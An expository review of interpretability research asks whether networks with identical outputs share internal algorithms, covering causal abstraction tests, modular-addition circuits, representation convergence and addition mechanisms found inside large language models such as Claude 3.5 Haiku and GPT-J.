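The arrows show which quantities determine which others. Both algorithms always give the same answer, so we can't tell which one the network uses by checking its sums. To test the first algorithm, we choose a part of the network that might hold *S*, the sum *x* + *y*. We run the network on one set of numbers, replace that part's activity with the activity it had for another set, and let the network finish. If the part holds *S*, the output should be the sum of the first two numbers from the second set and the last number from the first set.

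Suppose we run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and take the replacement activity from a run on 5, 9 and 4:

| What the replaced part holds | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| *x* + *y* | (5 + 9) + 3 | 17 |
| *y* + *z* | 1 + (9 + 4) | 14 |
| The whole sum | 5 + 9 + 4 | 18 |

The test can distinguish the two orders of addition only if the numbers chosen make them predict different outputs. If the replacement activity came from a run on 4, 5 and 6, both orders would predict 12, since 4 + 5 + 3 and 1 + 5 + 6 are equal.

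Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction. They also have to test the algorithm's other quantities, such as *z*. If every swap gives the predicted output, the algorithm is a correct description of the network at a coarser grain. This mapping from network to algorithm resembles Chandaria and colleagues' map *g* from physical states to algorithmic ones, but it comes with a procedure for checking it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this approach as an account of what it means for a system to implement a computation.

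A network rarely stores a quantity in a separate group of neurons. It may spread *x* + *y* over hundreds of neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore often learn a rotation of the network's activity to try to isolate the quantity in some of the rotated coordinates, and then swap only those coordinates.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (*x*, *y* and *z*) without mistakes. In the first four layers, the model held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it had added them all. Between those layers, the assumption that it adds *x* and *y* first predicted the swaps better than either of the other two possible orders, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't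 use *z* when it processes *y*. But even this order predicted only some of the swaps correctly.

If only 70% of swaps work, the proposed algorithm might be roughly right, or the network might be doing something quite different. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so they assigned different algorithms to different inputs. This explained more inputs at high accuracy than any single algorithm did. They also note that the hypothesis "the network holds the whole sum" passes every swap at every layer, because it doesn't specify how the network computes the sum. A perfect score is therefore good evidence for an algorithm only if the algorithm has intermediate steps that could have failed the test.

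### When more than one algorithm fits

A network can also pass every swap for two incompatible algorithms. Suppose a network computes *a* = *x* + *y*, *b* = *y* + *z* and *c* = *y*, and outputs *a* + *b* − *c*. When *x*, *y* and *z* are 1, 2 and 3, the output is 3 + 5 − 2 = 6. If we replace *a* with its value for the inputs 5, 9 and 4, the output becomes 14 + 5 − 2 = 17, as it should if the network adds *x* and *y* first. If we replace *b* instead, the output becomes 3 + 13 − 2 = 14, as it should if the network adds *y* and *z* first.

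The other quantities don't settle which order is right either. Someone who favours the first order can say that *b* and *c* together hold *z*, since *b* − *c* = *z*, and someone who favours the second can say that *a* and *c* together hold *x*. Both can support their claims with successful swaps.

Replacing *c* alone gives 3 + 5 − 9 = −1, which neither order predicts for any of its quantities. This reveals a third part of the network, which both accounts had grouped with another part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case where intervening on single components likewise leaves only one explanation, but this does not always work.

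Researchers call the part of a network that produces a given behaviour a *circuit*. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one circuit can fit many algorithms, and one algorithm can fit many circuits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reasonably concludes that such evidence picks out a class of explanations rather than a single true one. We can still be confident of any feature that all the explanations in the class share.

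*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious problem. The rotations that researchers use are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping between network and algorithm to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this mapping can be as complicated as we like, *any* algorithm for a task fits *any* network that performs it. The proof also relies on assumptions they consider reasonable: the possible inputs are countable, as texts are; each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output; and the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

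The reason is similar to the worry about powerful probes. If a layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough mapping can compute what any algorithm would have calculated from that input and relabel the layer's activity to match. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network may do something else.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. They used sentences like "Ana and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", which a model should complete with "Ana". The algorithm they tested begins by checking the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear mapping, it fitted models from the Pythia family perfectly even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. With a linear mapping, it came close to a perfect fit only in the largest model they tested, after that model had finished training.

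Finding the right circuit is difficult even with a suitable mapping. A network with 100 components has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, and real models have far more components. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Adolfi and colleagues that finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable. Researchers can still find small circuits that work, but they usually can't rule out a smaller or quite different one that works as well.

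### Restricting the mapping

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple mappings. The linear mapping in their experiment did distinguish trained models from random ones, as a useful test should. Linear mappings have also worked well in models trained on Othello, where they can be used to edit the model's internal representation of the board.

However, this assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always do so. If a linear mapping fails, the network may lack the algorithm or may store the algorithm's quantities in another format. Trying more powerful mappings can't tell us which, because a powerful enough mapping will succeed for every algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A partial solution is to report how complicated the mapping has to be.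 In their experiments, simpler mappings became sufficient as training progressed. This trend is informative even though the most complicated mapping's perfect score is not.

Another reply is to require the mapping to work on new cases. The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but the mapping in the proof depends on complete knowledge of the network and the inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. In the experiments, however, the researchers did train nonlinear mappings that scored well on held-out examples. As with shortcuts, a random sample of familiar cases is not a hard enough test. Li and colleagues used a much harder one when they tested unreachable boards, as did Chawla and colleagues when they used a probe from one game to edit another.

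### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

We may be able to tell whether two systems work the same way without knowing what either is doing. Sun and Toneva call this question *interpretive equivalence*. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their test relies on changes that shouldn't matter. They take each network and alter components that have no effect on the task, which gives many variants that work the same way. They then check whether two variants of the first network are more alike inside than a variant of the first and a variant of the second. They do the same starting from the second network. Two sets of activity count as alike if a linear map can turn one into the other with little error. If the networks use the same algorithm, each comparison should be a toss-up. With *n* rounds of two comparisons each,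 and *s* cases where the variants of the same network were at least as alike, the score is

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

For 100 rounds, *s* = 100 gives a score of 1, while *s* = 190 gives 0.1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew because they had written the algorithms by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and checked the result, and two counted to find duplicates. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same algorithm had high scores. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting ones. The method therefore distinguished networks with nearly the same behaviour and gave some indication of how different their algorithms were.

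Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Ana and Ben. Other researchers had already concluded that the two families use different circuits for this task. Pairs of models from the same family had average scores of 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. A few of the mixed pairs scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

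This is one of the most promising methods for our question, because it tests sameness directly and has been checked against known answers. But researchers must correctly identify the components that don't matter, or the variants won't all use the same algorithm. The similarity measure is also linear, so it could miss a shared algorithm in an unusual format. Sun and Toneva also prove that similar activity limits how different two algorithms can be, but the limit is loose if the algorithm is described so coarsely that very different circuits fit the description.

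### What an internal test must do

An internal test can distinguish shared organization from matching behaviour only if a system that behaves the same but is organized differently would probably fail it. If the test puts no restriction on the mapping, such a system would probably pass. Passing would then be no better evidence of shared organization than the message "carry the 1" is once counting devices display it too.

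We can estimate how often different networks pass the test by trying it on some of them. An untrained network should fail, and so should one built to get the same answers in another way. The test should include at least one rival algorithm and use inputs for which the competing algorithms predict different outputs. Researchers should choose the type of mapping before they see the results, and test the fitted mapping on cases unlike those they used to fit it.

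The test has to change the network's activity, altering components both individually and in groups. Even then, a successful change shows only that the chosen part can affect the output. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that researchers often leave unstated, such as that they have found every route from input to output and that their change hasn't activated a dormant one. In the Othello network, switching off the neurons for one pattern often left the move fairly probable, so the network clearly had other routes. Researchers making claims about organization should therefore state how much of the behaviour the algorithm explains and at what level of detail.

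To show that two systems *share* an organization, we also have to test both of them. We can do this with two networks because we can record and replace any number inside either one. But nobody can pause a person halfway through a sum and replace the brain activity that holds the first two numbers with activity from another sum. Testing a network for a human algorithm therefore depends on having the right theory of how people do the task, as Da Pelo and colleagues' scoring system does.

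## Small networks with the same outputs and different internals

This obstacle disappears when both systems are artificial networks. Some are small enough to run on every possible input, so we can confirm that their outputs always match and then examine how much their internals differ.

### Adding on a clock face

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 on a 12-hour face. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12, which gives only 3,481 possible questions. Some of the networks had a normal attention mechanism, while in others it gave every token the same fixed weight.

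An earlier team, led by Neel Nanda, had found that networks with normal attention use what Zhong and colleagues call the *clock* method. It treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour face each hour is 30°, so 4 is at 120° and 8 is at 240°. Together they make 360°, which is back at 12, or 0. The network stores each number as a point on a circle, with the cosine and sine of its angle as coordinates, so it needs two trigonometric identities to add the angles:

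cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 4 and 8, the first identity gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and the second gives 0, and (1, 0) is the point at 12. Both identities require multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this multiplication, but it is harder for layers that only compute weighted sums and apply ReLU.

The *pizza* method avoids multiplication by averaging the two points and doubling the angle of their midpoint to get the sum. The midpoint of 4 and 8 is in the direction of 6, or 180°, and doubling that gives 360°, which is the same as 0°. The midpoint of 1 and 11 is in the direction of 12, or 0°, which doubling leaves unchanged. Every pair that adds up to 12 has its midpoint on the line through 6 and 12, and each other sum has its own line. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.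 ReLU units can double an angle approximately, because they can compute absolute values and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*.

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The pair 1 and 7 has the same midpoint but a different sum. A second circle can help. If its numbers are 60° apart instead of 30°, 4 and 10 both land at 240°. For any opposite pair, the answer on the ordinary face is directly across from this shared point. For 4 and 10, that is 60°, or 2, which is the correct sum on a clock.

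No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, and two that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined relied mainly on three circles. When they kept one circle, the network got 33% of sums right, compared with 91% when they kept three.

### Telling the methods apart

Both networks answered every question correctly, so Zhong and colleagues used two other measures to distinguish them. One compares how an answer's score changes when the stored point for the first number moves slightly with how it changes when the second number's point does. In the pizza method, only the average of the two points matters, so the two effects should be the same. In the clock method, each effect depends on the other number. The effects were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the one with normal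 attention.

The other measure is how much a network's confidence depends on the distance between the two numbers. The pizza method favours the right answer less clearly when the midpoint of the numbers is closer to the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 7 is 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge, but the midpoint of 4 and 8 is only halfway. The clock method doesn't have this weakness. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the normal one 0.85, on a scale where 0 means that confidence depends entirely on the distance and 1 means that it doesn't depend on it at all.

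This second measure uses only the networks' outputs. The networks give the same answers but differ in how strongly they favour them, so a more detailed record of their behaviour reveals the difference in method, much as speed and errors do for our two adders.

To find out what determines which method a network uses, Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and normal attention in different proportions. Networks tended to use the clock method when their attention was mostly normal and the pizza method when it was mostly fixed, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention to switch to the clock method. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once, on different circles, but most used neither in a recognizable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.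 Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods those networks use for later study.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow the same algorithm if we describe it more abstractly. The three circles in the pizza network illustrate this. The first circle has 59 places, and each number is 17 places on from the one before. Numbers that differ by 7 are therefore neighbours, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is two full turns and one place more. If the answer is 30, it is hard to distinguish from 23 or 37 on this circle. The other two circles are spaced differently, so the numbers closest to 30 are 10 and 50 on the second and 26 and 34 on the third, and only 30 scores well on all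 three.

This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. McCracken and colleagues call the networks' version approximate, because each circle favours a group of nearby candidates instead of an exact set. They found it in clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention. They also predicted that the number of circles would grow with the logarithm of the modulus (59 in the earlier example), so squaring the modulus would only about double the number of circles. Their measurements matched this prediction.

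This claim is compatible with the distinction between clock and pizza because it describes the networks at a more abstract level. McCracken and colleagues compare the two to different implementations of one search procedure. A claim this abstract is informative only if it rules something out, and this one does so by making a prediction about the number of circles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, dispute the finer distinction too. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs and studied whole groups of neurons together. If a network with normal attention used the clock method, each pair of inputs should end up on the rim of a circle after the attention step. Instead, the pairs filled a disc, as midpoints do. They also filled a disc in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja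 and colleagues conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

The team has strong evidence for the shape of this one layer, partly because they re-examined an original network. But that shape doesn't explain why the two kinds of network scored so differently on sensitivity to each input, so they probably still work differently in some way. In a fourth design, which received the two numbers side by side without adding them first, the pairs lay on the surface of a doughnut. Flattening the doughnut in a certain way produces the disc, so the team counts all four designs as variations on one form.

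The view that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, known as *universality*, has been challenged before. McCracken and colleagues recount that researchers extended the clock method to a family of related tasks, including combining permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. Stander and colleagues then analyzed networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found a different kind of circuit. McCracken and colleagues think that these circuits also fit their more abstract description.

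### Two networks that draw the same skull

All of those networks learned by *gradient descent*, the standard procedure of repeatedly adjusting the weights a little to reduce the error. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that reached the same behaviour in very different ways. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning a colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. Each neuron also responds to every pixel with a certain strength, so its activity can be viewed as a picture too.

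Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred the original networks. The site showed them 15 pictures, they chose the ones they liked, and it produced new pictures by altering the networks that had made those. Visitors could carry on from each other's results, and most had no particular picture in mind. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with an equivalent layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. Its picture looks the same as the original. Kumar and colleagues compare the bred network to a human brain and the trained one to a language model trained to imitate the brain's output, though they call the analogy imperfect.

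In the original, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the copy, most neurons show irregular patches that look nothing like a skull, and the left and right halves of the image match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect each other.

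They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the original skull network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In a network that draws an apple, changing a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the copies, similar changes usually distort the picture and break its symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how two representations can be equivalent when we only observe them but differ when we intervene.

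Kumar and colleagues conclude that fracture would harm a larger system in three ways. The system would be less creative, because someone who doesn't grasp that faces are symmetric can't vary one face to invent another. It would generalize worse where examples are scarce, because a rule learned in one area wouldn't carry over to another. It would also learn less efficiently. If a model did arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics, a better method learned in one subject wouldn't help in the other.

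The experiment clearly shows that networks with identical behaviour can be organized differently. It supports the three conclusions less well. The copy was trained on every pixel of its picture, so it has almost nothing left to generalize to. The effects of changing the weights are also better evidence of how a network would respond to further training than of its creativity, since a trained language model writes new things in response to new inputs without any change to its weights.

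Pictures of single neurons wouldn't reveal whether the copy represents the skull neatly in combinations of neurons. Kumar and colleagues ran two tests that make this unlikely, although they acknowledge that they didn't try every way of combining the neurons. First, they redrew the copy's activity along its main directions of variation, and it looked only slightly tidier. Second, they changed weights in random combinations, and the original's image still varied in meaningful ways while the copy's still became distorted. Copies built only from ReLU units, which are more typical of modern networks, were just as disorganized.

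Gradient descent may not be the main cause. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's own evolutionary method to reproduce finished pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which hints at the same problem. If aiming at a fixed target causes the problem, imitators are especially at risk because they are trained to match a target.

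### From one picture to a large model

A network that draws one skull differs greatly from a chatbot. It is trained on no other skulls, so representing symmetry once and reusing it does little to reduce its error. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might represent symmetry in a unified way, and that the architecture of large models may already help.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence of fracture in large models comes partly from inconsistent answers. In each of three trials, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can stop making mistakes and still be fractured, like the copy with its perfect skull. That is true, but once the mistakes are gone, the model's behaviour is no longer evidence of fracture, and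 only examining its internals can settle the question.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found a single addition mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The model uses this mechanism both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Under the fracture hypothesis, this kind of sharing is often missing. This finding doesn't refute the hypothesis for rarer topics, where Kumar and colleagues expect the most fracture because there are few training examples.

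### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Larger networks give more reason to expect convergence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2015 onwards, which found that networks with different random starting weights often develop similar features. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a much bolder version, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that models become more alike internally as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text, because images and text reflect the same reality.

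To test this, researchers check whether two models' representations place the same items close together. Suppose we give an image model 1,000 photographs and a language model their captions. For a photograph of a beagle, we list the ten photographs nearest to it in the image model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. If three of the listed photographs have their captions on the second list, the overlap is 30%, compared with about 1% by chance.

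Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size alone can raise its similarity scores. They corrected for this by calculating the scores expected when items are randomly mismatched. After the correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of items no longer showed much convergence, but overlap between neighbours still did. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest form of convergence Aristotelian. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the overlap still increases with model size, although the distances between neighbours differ between models.

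The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction can remove the overall trend because of how it handles the choice of best-matching layers. Overall convergence therefore remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a common measure of overall similarity, where 1 means identical. Untrained models scored 0.86 with one another, while trained ones scored only 0.61. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from sharing an architecture. Among trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, the study found that representations of the input converged, but the later processing that turned them into answers did not.

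Given all this, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) seems to go too far in calling the evidence for convergence overwhelming, and it also notes that different measures of similarity disagree. There is good evidence, though, that capable models agree on which things are alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this agreement. It suggests, more cautiously, that models converge on a shared statistical model of what generates their data.

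Two systems can have the same representations and still use different procedures. The clock and pizza methods, for example, start from exactly the same circle of numbers and differ only in what they do with it. Similarly, two models, or a model and a person, may group the same concepts together but reason with them in different ways.

### What narrows the range of solutions

Larger networks seem to be more alike internally in some cases and less alike in others. On a fixed and fairly easy task, extra layers can give a network more ways to succeed, which may be why circles were rarer in the deeper transformers. Among large models, however, agreement on neighbours increases with size. The variety of the training data may matter more here than size itself, because developers usually train larger models on more varied data, and each new kind of data can rule out some solutions that worked before.

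The contravariance theorems lead us to expect fewer solutions to harder tasks. Modular addition and producing a single picture are among the easiest tasks, so we should expect the most variety there, and we can infer little from them about how much variety remains in systems that can hold a conversation. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models' representations were most alike on hard problems. But the theorems concern systems that succeed, and the models' reasoning failed on those problems, so this finding doesn't test the theorems.

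The evidence on network design and training method is better. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained picture networks by gradient descent, repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others. They scored each network by the share of its weights that they could change slightly without making the picture unrecognizable to an AI judge. Three standard ways of removing weights gave a score of 0. Their own method scored 18% to 28% for the skull, butterfly and apple, compared with 57% to 86% for the Picbreeder originals. For each picture, scores peaked at a particular number of layers.

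Changing what training rewards can also help. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the researchers behind the skull experiment, trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity. They rewarded the first network for being easy to compress as well as for drawing the right picture. Some networks trained this way drew a butterfly with much more symmetric internal activity, though the results varied with the random starting weights. The same method helped transformers learn division with 97 numbers. With the best version, they typically solved problems outside their training set after 8,000 training steps, compared with 98,000 without the method. So gradient descent can reach tidier solutions, but training only for the right output doesn't reliably produce them.

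*From Plato to Aristotle* draws a similar conclusion from thousands of training runs, finding that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably across runs. This matters for comparisons with people, who learn very differently from language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that schoolchildren learn arithmetic before calculus, while a language model is trained on both at once and may develop separate, cruder arithmetic for calculus. That is speculation, but researchers could test it by training two models on the same text in different orders and comparing how they add.

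## What has been found inside large language models

Addition is a good first test for a large language model because we know the method that schools teach and can look for it inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They had it answer 36 + 59 without writing out any steps.

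Most neurons in a model like this respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' activity with 30 million simpler units, called *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, then checked the main links by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

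### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers found two parallel paths inside Claude as it added two numbers. On one, features for the approximate sizes of the numbers led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

Claude stores the table of single-digit sums in its weights, much as most people have it in memory. But in this account, Claude doesn't carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, because the rough path, which estimates the sum, supplies the tens.

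The two methods could produce the same mistake. To give the right answer, the rough estimate has to fall within 5 of the true sum. If the true sum were 95 and the estimate 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is ten too low, like the answer from a column adder that loses a carry. But an estimate can also be too high, and a bad estimate can cause errors in sums that need no carry. For 32 + 57, an estimate of 95 would lead to 99 instead of 89. Errors of ten in sums with no carry could therefore help an outside observer tell the methods apart.

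The researchers also asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. When the researchers traced the features behind the 95 in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Like the invented counting adder that displays "carry the 1", Claude gives the schoolroom explanation but adds by a different method. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned the two things separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its answers.

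People misdescribe their own thinking too. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues mention experiments on choice blindness, in which people give reasons for a choice they didn't make. They also write that genuine introspection in humans is largely limited to slow, step-by-step processes. Column addition is such a process, so someone who does a sum on paper and reports carrying a 1 is usually right.

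Claude's explanation might also be right if it wrote the columns out. The carried 1 would then be in the text Claude reads before calculating the next digit, and could affect that digit. The experiment shows only that we can't accept the explanation without checking it when the model produces the answer in one step.

Claude uses the same parts for addition in very different settings. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is some evidence that large models don't learn separate, cruder arithmetic for each subject, at least for sums this common.

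### A helix or a bag of rules?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77% and 98% right. Each model stores a number as a position on a line, together with positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use that word for the whole arrangement.

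They propose that the models add numbers by adding angles, as in the clock method for modular addition. On the circle with ten steps, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with 100 steps, each step is 3.6°, so the two numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95. A small error on this circle could give 94 or 97, but the ten-step circle rules those out because they don't end in 5. The line helps distinguish 95 from 195.

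To check that GPT-J, one of the three models, uses this structure, they gave the model sums with the wrong first number and replaced its activity for that number with the helix position of the right one. At the layer where this worked best, the score of the correct answer rose by an average of 7.2. Inserting the model's actual activity for the right number, which consists of 4,096 values, raised it by 8.3. The helix therefore captures most of what matters for the sum with only nine values. A control helix, fitted to the numbers in random order, had no such effect.

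GPT-J seems to add in stages. Attention copies the two helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the model combines two helices into one. That step distinguishes the clock method from the pizza method, so calling the process a clock is partly a guess.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had described arithmetic in such models differently, as a "bag of heuristics". They found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for a model to do arithmetic nearly as well as usual. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more probable. For 226 − 68,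 many such rules each raise the probability of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most probable answer.

The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of rule. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covers, which is a fairly loose standard.

Both teams studied GPT-J and a Pythia model of the same size, so their accounts can't both be right if they are incompatible. But the accounts mostly seem to describe the same thing at different levels. For example, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 fits both a rule about last digits and a position on the circle with ten steps. Claude's two paths also fit either description.

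Nikankin and colleagues describe addition as an unordered combination of rules, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark say the model first represents the sum and then converts it into an answer. The evidence for that intermediate step is good, because inserting a helix for the sum is enough to restore much of the correct answer's score. But a collection of rules could still produce that representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once, and found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

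The models do not carry digits on either account. This may be partly because all three read 36 as a single token, whereas someone adding on paper has the 3 and the 6 in separate columns. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma 2, a Google model that receives numbers one digit at a time, must need a further procedure to combine the digits.

### Intermediate steps and plans

On other tasks, the steps look more familiar. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin, partly by first working out that the state is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between the question and the answer, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found that the model used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step reasoning.

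Researchers also found planning in Claude. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line, and changing them there changed that line's likely last word. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

A person might take the same broad steps. Many people would think of Texas before Austin, and many poets choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. These steps are stronger evidence of shared organization than the finished answers are, because someone who saw only "Austin" couldn't tell whether Texas had played any part. But they reveal little about how a person or a model gets from one step to the next.

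### Changing an answer between layers

A language model passes every token through the same layers, but it may settle on an answer in an earlier or later layer. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) examined whether this process resembles what people go through when a tempting wrong answer competes with the right one. They tested 18 language models and two image-recognition models on six kinds of task.

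The researchers took the step that turns the last layer's activity into probabilities and applied it at every layer, which gives an idea of what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. One of their questions asks for the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield, though Chicago is much bigger. At each layer, they took the logarithm of Springfield's probability divided by Chicago's. A negative reading means that Chicago is ahead, and a reading of −3 means that it is about 20 times as probable. They then calculated how much of Chicago's greatest lead had gone by the last layer:

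change of mind = last reading (or 0 if it is positive) − lowest reading

If the lowest reading is positive, the score is 0. Here are four invented examples:

| Readings at four successive layers | Change of mind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, −0.5, 2 | 3 | Chicago led, then Springfield won |
| −1, −3, −2, −1 | 2 | Chicago's lead shrank, but it won |
| −1, −2, −2.5, −3 | 0 | Chicago's lead only grew |
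| 1, 1.5, 2, 2 | 0 | Springfield led throughout |

The models generally switched answers more from layer to layer when the wrong answer was tempting than when it wasn't (Marseille as the capital of France, for example). The exceptions were questions about logic and questions that played on gender stereotypes. On the harder capitals, GPT-2, the smallest model, typically ranked the wrong city higher at every layer, while the largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, ranked the right one higher throughout. A medium-sized model with 13 billion weights ranked the wrong city higher in early layers and the right one higher in later layers.

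The researchers compared the models with people using process measures. In their own experiments, they recorded how long people took to name a capital and how often they pressed backspace. They also used data from an earlier study in which 108 people moved a mouse to classify animals. Someone tempted to call a whale a fish may start moving towards "fish" before curving back to "mammal".

Measures of how a model's prediction changed from layer to layer often helped to predict these signs of hesitation, even after the researchers accounted for the final probabilities. They also helped when compared with a single middle layer. Bigger models predicted hesitation better on logic and on choosing between two possible capitals, but worse on classifying animals.

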